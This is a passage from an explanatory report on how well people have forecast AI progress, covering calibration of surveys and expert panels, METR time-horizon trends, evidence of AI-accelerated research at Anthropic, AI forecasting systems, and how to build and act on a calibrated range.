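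Steinhardt and the users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, made the best-calibrated forecasts in those contests. (An AI system first won the site's seasonal cup in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.) The superforecasters, who came from another site, Hypermind, made the largest errors. Many superforecasters earned the title in geopolitical tournaments, where assuming that little will change is often a good strategy.

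### The 2025 AI Digest survey

A more recent group forecast benchmark results much more accurately. Around the start of 2025, 421 people took a survey run by the website AI Digest and forecast where AI would stand at the end of that year. Epoch AI published the results. Some participants also gave 80% intervals, ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. These test calibration directly, because about 80% of the intervals should contain the answer if the forecasters are well calibrated.

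| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
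| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who call technology the top US problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the 684 intervals contained the result, which is almost perfect calibration. But these intervals provide much less evidence than 684 independent forecasts would, because everyone who answered a question was predicting the same outcome. The benchmarks also tend to rise together, so a group that guessed the overall pace correctly would look good on most of them, and a group that guessed it wrong would look bad on most of them. Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publication, so the share of intervals containing the result in that row may be slightly out of date.

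The combined forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, was almost exactly right, but partly because errors in opposite directions offset each other. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was roughly 30% below the final result, and the median after it was roughly 10% above.

Of all the benchmarks, forecasts were least accurate for Cybench. Judging by their written reasons, some participants thought the test was hard and did not extrapolate from the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might suggest their models could carry out cyberattacks.

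Participants did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. Their revenue forecast was about half the actual figure, partly because the survey's starting value used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 instead of the year-end total of about $6.4 billion. Many participants also expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold, so even from the correct starting value they would have predicted at most $19.2 billion. They overestimated public concern, predicting that the share of Americans naming technology as the country's main problem would be more than three times what it was.

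They also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own danger ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings, which gives an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge calibration. Epoch AI thinks participants underestimated how much a model could help a non-expert create a biological threat.

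The survey's participants were an unusual group, recruited mainly through X and AI Digest's own newsletter. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. They still underestimated AI revenue, so scepticism about AI is unlikely to explain the error.

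The survey's benchmark results give little support for the participants' median date of 2030 for human-level AI, because participants who gave later dates scored just as well. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* points out that a naive reading of the results would put human-level AI on track for 2030. Someone can predict next year's benchmark scores correctly and still think that benchmarks are a poor guide to when machines will replace workers. The project, which helped to create the survey, reported that three of its own staff ranked 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Each made their worst forecast by overestimating progress on a benchmark.

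### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, published ten forecasts in January 2026 and scored them in August in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026). In each of five fields, Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of doing one task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing a harder one.

| Field | 80% task | Status in August | 20% task | Status in August |
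|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon like a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a festival-style film of over ten minutes | Not done |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a much longer or better story game | Not done |
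| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted, with mathematics well ahead and logistics and video roughly on track. That faster pace is compatible with good calibration. A calibrated forecaster would expect four of the tasks given an 80% chance and one of the tasks given a 20% chance to succeed by the end of December. By August, three of the 80% tasks had succeeded, as had one of the 20% tasks if the mathematics paper qualifies.

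Scoring forecasts before their deadlines tends to make them look too cautious, because a success counts as soon as AI manages the task, while a failure cannot be counted until the deadline.

AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, but several people doubted that the agents could explain the work well enough to write the paper unaided. Cotra considered the forecast "beaten in spirit". A 20% forecast scores 0.64 if the answer is yes and 0.04 if it is no, so the ruling on this question alone changes the average of the ten scores by 0.06.

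Cotra also acknowledged choosing the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI systems. A list of vaguer goals, such as managing an awkward colleague, would probably have shown slower progress. Even so, when Cotra published the list, several people whose opinions Cotra respects called it somewhat too optimistic about AI.

### An expert panel and the Riemann hypothesis

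In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects forecasts from computer scientists, AI industry staff, economists and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts estimated between 18 August and 15 September 2025 the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of these mathematical problems since 2000.

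| Deadline | Median expert | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3% to 20% |
| 2030 | 20% | 10% to 50% |
| 2040 | 60% | 30% to 81% |

The first AI solution came a year later. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, released on 8 September 2026, presented a proof that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down in a finite time. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had worked with Claude to write 17 million lines of Lean code, and two independent groups of Lean specialists confirmed the proof the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

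The experts' 10% has a Brier score of 0.81 as a forecast of what AI could do by the end of 2027. But the official answer to LEAP's question will almost certainly be "no", which would give the same 10% an excellent score of 0.01.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognizes the solution. The institute requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication. Mayland put the chance of a solution counting by the end of 2027 at 2%, because it would have had to be published by the end of 2025. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, both well above the median expert's forecasts.

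The experts' 10% forecast therefore reflected beliefs about both AI and a prize committee. Some wrote that the two-year rule made the early dates nearly impossible, whatever AI could do. Others doubted the technology, and one wrote that current AI did not seem capable of such creative mathematics. That may have been true in September 2025, but it was a poor guide to what AI could do the following year. Many of the more optimistic forecasters relied on a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that a solution was a year or a year and a half away. OpenAI produced a solution 20 months after that statement.

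The 20% forecast for 2030 now looks low, since there is time for the two-year wait. It could still turn out right if the Clay Institute acts slowly or declines to award the prize. The institute took more than seven years to award its only prize so far, and it has not decided whether to award one to Alpöge. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

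Later forecasts are better evidence that the proof surprised people. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

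People look up old forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis because somebody has now proved it. If a calibrated panel gives each of 30 unrelated breakthroughs a 10% chance, about three should happen, and those three will get nearly all the attention. To judge LEAP fairly, researchers need to score every question with a known answer, including the dull ones.

As with the proof, experts underestimated AI progress on another LEAP question. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The jump was smaller than it looks, because the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had together already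 solved three.

### A correction and the panel's later timelines

The wording of a question can also change what its answer means. The Forecasting Research Institute's first LEAP report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI surpasses every human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. But the institute had asked the experts what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose that scenario as the best match for reality.

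Someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" would answer 23%, but so might someone who sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected the report in late 2025 to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the scenario. Nobody can calculate a Brier score from that figure, because it is a predicted share of votes rather than a probability.

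For the panel's next question about very advanced AI, in April and May 2026, panellists estimated the probability that most of them would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The Forecasting Research Institute defined this as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert and the median superforecaster both put the probability at 80%.

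If it does happen, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Combining the experts' median answers gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 (0.8 × 25%), 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the even-chance year is between 2050 and 2065. News reports could easily give it as 2050.

The panel's short-term forecasts from the same survey already looked likely to be too low before the survey closed. Panellists predicted the longest software task that any AI system would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, with more than seven months of the year left, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

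This does not mean that 2050 is too late by a similar factor, but it does give the panellists a reason to check whether their later dates rest on the same assumptions about the pace of progress. The 2050 date depends on every kind of office work, on cost and on a panel's opinions, and nobody can tell whether accuracy on short-run questions carries over to long-run ones until the long-run questions are answered. The panellists had already revised some of their views. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040, and the superforecasters, who had started lower, moved about twice as far.

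## How to make a calibrated forecast of AI capabilities

The LEAP panellists forecast the longest software task that an AI system would complete by the end of 2026. A similar question for 2027 is what the longest 50% time horizon measured by METR will be. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes with a 50% success rate. A single number would almost certainly be wrong, so a calibrated forecaster would give an 80% range.

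### A question that can be settled

"How good will AI be at long tasks next year?" leaves too much to argue about afterwards. A better version is:

What is the longest 50% time horizon, as a point estimate, that METR will have published for a public model by the end of 20 November 2027?

That date is a year after METR published its 27-hour figure. The question still needs rules for awkward cases, and METR's past practice suggests several. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had affected its measurements, so the question could be resolved using the figure on METR's website at the deadline, even if METR later revises it. The rules should also cover whether a preview of a model counts as "public" and how to resolve the question if METR reports only that a horizon is "more than 100 hours".

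METR does not measure the time horizon of every model. In mid-2026, its list of recent models without one included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A measurement takes at least one to two weeks, and METR may publish the result much later. The answer to a forecasting question based on these measurements therefore depends partly on METR's workload and may lag behind what the best models can do.

### From a doubling time to a range

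The past trend in AI task horizons is the natural starting point for a forecast, but the doubling time depends on the period measured. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August. Poleg, in *The Task Horizon*, reports METR's fitted estimate of about 129 days for models since 2023. The table applies these doubling times and two later METR estimates to a 27-hour horizon.

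| Period behind the estimate | Doubling time | Horizon after one more year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 210 days | 90 hours |
| 2024 | 185 days | 106 hours |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 176 hours |
| 2023 to April 2026 | 129 days | 192 hours |
| METR's November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 272 hours |
| Since 2024, as estimated in January 2026 | 89 days | 463 hours |

The highest answer is five times the lowest, so a forecaster who picks only one row is overconfident. Assigning probabilities to different doubling times is better. For example, a forecaster might see a 10% chance that the doubling time will be longer than 8 months, a 50% chance that it will be shorter than 4 months, and a 10% chance that it will be shorter than 2.5 months.

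| Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Horizon | Chance of a longer horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.5 | 76 hours | 90% |
| 4 months | 3 | 216 hours | 50% |
| 2.5 months | 4.8 | 752 hours | 10% |

The middle value is slightly slower than METR's latest figure because that figure is faster than most earlier estimates and may be partly due to luck. The outer values are slightly beyond the slowest and fastest rows of the first table.

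### Measurement error and a measure that may disappear

METR's time horizon figures are often off by a factor of two, or one doubling. If an error scales every horizon equally, it doesn't change the growth from this year's figure to next year's, so it affects the forecast only if METR re-times or replaces its tasks. METR is quite likely to do so, because in January 2026 it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

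If the measurement error is independent of the error in the doubling time, the forecaster can combine them by adding their squares:

- Below the middle: √(1.5² + 1²) = 1.80 doublings
- Above the middle: √(1.8² + 1²) = 2.06 doublings

If the 80% range for measurement error is a factor of two in either direction, the overall 80% range widens from 76–752 hours to about 62–900 hours.

METR might also publish only a lower limit, or move to another measure, instead of giving a figure, because timing people on such long tasks is slow and expensive. A 216-hour task is more than five weeks of full-time work. Timing three people on each of 20 such tasks would take about 13,000 hours and cost roughly $650,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour.

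That outcome is more likely if progress is fast. Suppose the horizon is equally likely to be above or below 216 hours, and METR would publish a usable figure in 90% of cases where it is below but only 60% of cases where it is above. The chance of a usable figure is then 75%, and the chance of a usable figure above 216 hours is 30%, so only 40% of usable figures would be above 216 hours. A forecaster who ignored this would tend to guess too high, even with a perfect understanding of AI.

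### Testing for a change of trend

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: METR's time horizon, Epoch's own index, a combination of mathematics results, and a combination of results on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. The researchers fitted eight curves to the early data, from a straight line to a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. They checked how well each curve predicted later results, which is a harder test than fitting results already known. The predictions mainly covered the following six months, and the researchers repeated the test as they added data.

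Progress had sped up on every measure except WeirdML. Two straight lines described the trend best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. For time horizons, a straight line means steady doubling. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as older ones. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch could not settle on one growth rate.

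On WeirdML, a single straight line worked best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and cannot use outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. The data also include only about a year from before reasoning models appeared, which makes a bend hard to detect.

For the worked forecast, the speed-up is a good reason to give little weight to doubling times from before 2024. It is weak evidence that the trend will change again, because it came with a particular change in how companies train and run models.

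### METR's study inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides evidence of a later bend. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

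METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research caused about 80% of the speed-up. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and seldom contributes on its own. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), some employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence.

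The size of the speed-up depends on the analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimates ran from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it treated the benchmarks. Rodriguez's *AI is now building AI twice as fast* reports the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user fitted such a jump and still found a steeper slope after it. OpenAI's figures, reported in iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), suggest a smaller change at the company, with 16.4 index points a year since August 2025 compared with 14 in Epoch's estimate of the trend since late 2024.

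| Analysis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3) |
| Anthropic's capability index, including unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Earlier Anthropic estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| A jump at Mythos and a steeper slope (dprkay) | 1.63 |
| A jump at Mythos (Ord) | 1.4 |
| Including other companies' models | 1.4 |
| OpenAI's recent pace against Epoch's longer trend | 1.17 |

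METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics also question METR's independence, because it relies on the company's cooperation. The redacted part of the case is best treated as the opinion of well-placed experts. That opinion is somewhat more credible because, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up.

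A rival explanation is that spending and other inputs grew faster. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that this appears to explain much of the acceleration, according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but spending also pays for staff, data, experiments and the AI agents themselves. Both explanations could be partly right, and Imas and Garicano's analysis does not establish how much of the gain came from AI.

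The forecast depends on the cause of the speed-up, which affects how long it will last. If better AI is producing better AI, progress could keep accelerating. If the cause is unusually fast growth in spending, the speed-up will last only as long as that growth does. METR saw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

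Halving METR's doubling time of 3.6 months because Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed would be a mistake, since the November estimate already includes public models built during the faster period. Naam's rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon gives a rougher check. By that rule, OpenAI's 16.4 points a year imply a doubling time of 3.7 months and a horizon of about 260 hours. Anthropic's recent trend on METR's chart, which dprkay reads as about 29 points a year, implies a doubling time of 2.1 months and a horizon of about 1,500 hours.

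The higher figure comes from applying a rule for one index to another, and part of Anthropic's progress was catching up with rivals. But the question is about the best model from any company, so the fastest company matters most. A forecaster could reasonably raise the top of the 80% range from 900 hours to 1,500 and leave the rest unchanged.

### What other forecasting methods add

Taking the median of many forecasts has the best support. It clearly improved accuracy in the 2022 tournament, and teams consistently beat individuals in a randomised trial cited in Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*. The median also limits the effect of extreme answers. If three people forecast 76, 216 and 752 hours, the median is 216 and the mean is 348.

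Pooling forecasts does not remove an error that all the forecasters share. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 15% to 30% in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected much either. A median of such forecasts would have been too low. Organisers can reduce this risk by recruiting people who disagree and recording each person's forecast before any discussion.

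A base rate is how often something similar has happened before. For this question, a useful one is how much the doubling time changes from year to year. It fell from about 185 days in 2024 to 135 in 2025 and about 110 in METR's latest update. A forecaster who assumed each time that the previous rate would continue would have underestimated a year's growth by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7. This is a reason to set the middle value of a doubling-time forecast below 110 days (3.6 months). However, two changes are a tiny sample, and METR altered its tasks in between.

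Splitting a question into parts can reveal a possibility that a single guess would hide, such as the chance here that METR publishes no figure. The evidence that splitting improves accuracy is indirect. One of the best AI forecasting systems breaks questions into sub-questions, but it also searches for news and pools several models, so we can't tell from its success which step helped. Splitting makes a forecast worse when the forecaster treats connected parts as independent.

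A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. For example, a forecast of AI capabilities could depend on whether the industry slows down, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for in September 2026. Suppose an effective slowdown has a 20% chance of happening, and the chance of a horizon above 216 hours is 15% with a slowdown and 59% without it. The overall chance is then 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 59%, or about 50%. If a slowdown begins, the forecaster can switch to 15% immediately.

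Only one of the two conditions will occur, so nobody can score the forecast for the other. The difference between 59% and 15% also may not be the effect of slowing down. Companies might agree to slow down because progress had been alarmingly fast, in which case horizons could be long despite the agreement.

Early indicators help a forecaster notice a change before the deadline. One is the index gain over six months, which under Naam's rule would be about 4, 7.5 or 12 points for doubling times of 8, 4 or 2.5 months, respectively. Another is the success rate on real work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), this rate doubled on two-to-four-hour tasks between March and October, though it also depends on which tasks researchers choose to delegate.

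Spending is a weaker indicator because it measures inputs rather than results. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. Yet iXBT reports that staff credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Forecasters also have to decide how much to revise their forecasts when new evidence arrives. Suppose someone gives the 8-month, 4-month and 2.5-month paths chances of 25%, 50% and 25%. After six months, these paths lead to 45, 76 and 143 hours, and METR reports 140. That is almost exactly on the fastest path, but the error in METR's estimate is so large that the 4-month path is still slightly more likely, with revised chances of about 5%, 49% and 46%.

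Setting the dates of such revisions in advance protects against both neglecting the forecast and overreacting to news. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz argued that many people who shortened their timelines after METR's study should have done so months earlier, and that some were now going too far. Good Judgment gives an example from finance. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, markets shifted towards expecting US interest rates to stop rising. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts because the central bank had not signalled a pause, and they were right.

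Forecasters can learn more from a wrong forecast if they wrote down their reasons for it. In August 2025, Greenblatt recorded that reasonably compelling arguments had existed for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by then. GPT-5 had reached only 2 hours and 17 minutes. A year later, Greenblatt's error was to expect too little progress. Without a record, a forecaster could easily remember only one of these mistakes. Written reasons can still be bad, though, and a detailed argument can make its author too confident.

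### AI forecasters

Some AI systems may now forecast as accurately as superforecasters. The evidence comes mainly from ForecastBench, a benchmark that combines dataset questions about regularly updated figures, such as share prices, with market questions from public forecasting platforms.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no system had done before. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above superforecasters in preliminary results.

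"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure is 14% to 16%. These results don't establish a difference in accuracy, but there could still be a modest one.

Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters and so has a stake in the answer, objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024. The forecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to how superforecasters work. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts statistically for the different questions but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

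Another objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. A system that repeats the market price can score well, but it adds nothing to a pool of forecasts that already includes the market. Researchers could test for copying by giving a system a false price and measuring how far its forecast moves.

The Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the superforecasters beat both the market and the AI, which relied heavily on market-based trackers and did about as well as the market. Before a rate cut in September 2025, the superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, the market was in the low 90s and the AI had dropped below 90%. The difference in accuracy on this one event was small, since a 90% forecast would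 have had a Brier score of 0.01, where 0 is perfect.

Live tournaments avoid the problem of old human forecasts. Good Judgment notes that professionals had beaten AI systems by a large margin in all of Metaculus's quarterly competitions. An AI system won the site's seasonal cup in September 2026, which is more recent evidence in favour of AI but comes from a different contest. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. That round would have to let them work in teams and update their forecasts to answer Good Judgment's main objection.

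For the METR question, it makes sense to include a few AI systems in the pool and to have them check for new results every day. They should make their first forecasts without seeing the human ones. Several copies of one model should count as a single forecaster, because they are likely to make the same mistakes.

### Deciding in advance what to do

An 80% range of 62 to 1,500 hours is too wide for a plan that depends on one number, but an organisation can still use it to decide now what it will do at each level. The table gives an invented example for a software company whose agents work on a payment system. Its probabilities come from the widened forecast and assume that METR can still measure the horizon.

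| Longest horizon | Chance | What the company will do |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 hours | 20% | Keep its present limits on agents |
| 100 to 500 hours | 50% | Finish automatic tests for every part of the payment system |
| Over 500 hours | 30% | Also have a second team audit a sample of agents' work every week |

The company should start on better tests now, because there is about an 80% chance it will need them. It can wait to hire the audit team but should find out how long hiring would take. It should also choose a substitute measure in advance, such as a specified gain on Epoch's index, in case METR stops publishing time horizons.

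The company should base any decision to give agents more freedom on audits of its own work, not on a rise in METR's figure, because agents' success rates inside AI companies were far below what benchmarks implied. A rise in an outside figure is a better reason to take precautions, since unnecessary precautions do less harm than giving agents too much freedom.

Anthropic's experience shows why the trigger needs an exact definition. The company had set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, it planned to have made its models harder to steal and to be closely monitoring its own AI development. In August 2026, it reported a less than twofold speed-up. According to Rodriguez, METR calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),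 METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from July's models were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Rodriguez reports that Anthropic later said, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it had crossed its line and was evaluating the implications. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in either figure. A better rule would specify how likely a crossing must be before the company acts. METR's estimate of 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, implies roughly a 40% chance that the true speed-up was at least 2. That would have required the precautions under a rule to act at a 25% chance, but not under a rule that waited for the best estimate to reach 2.
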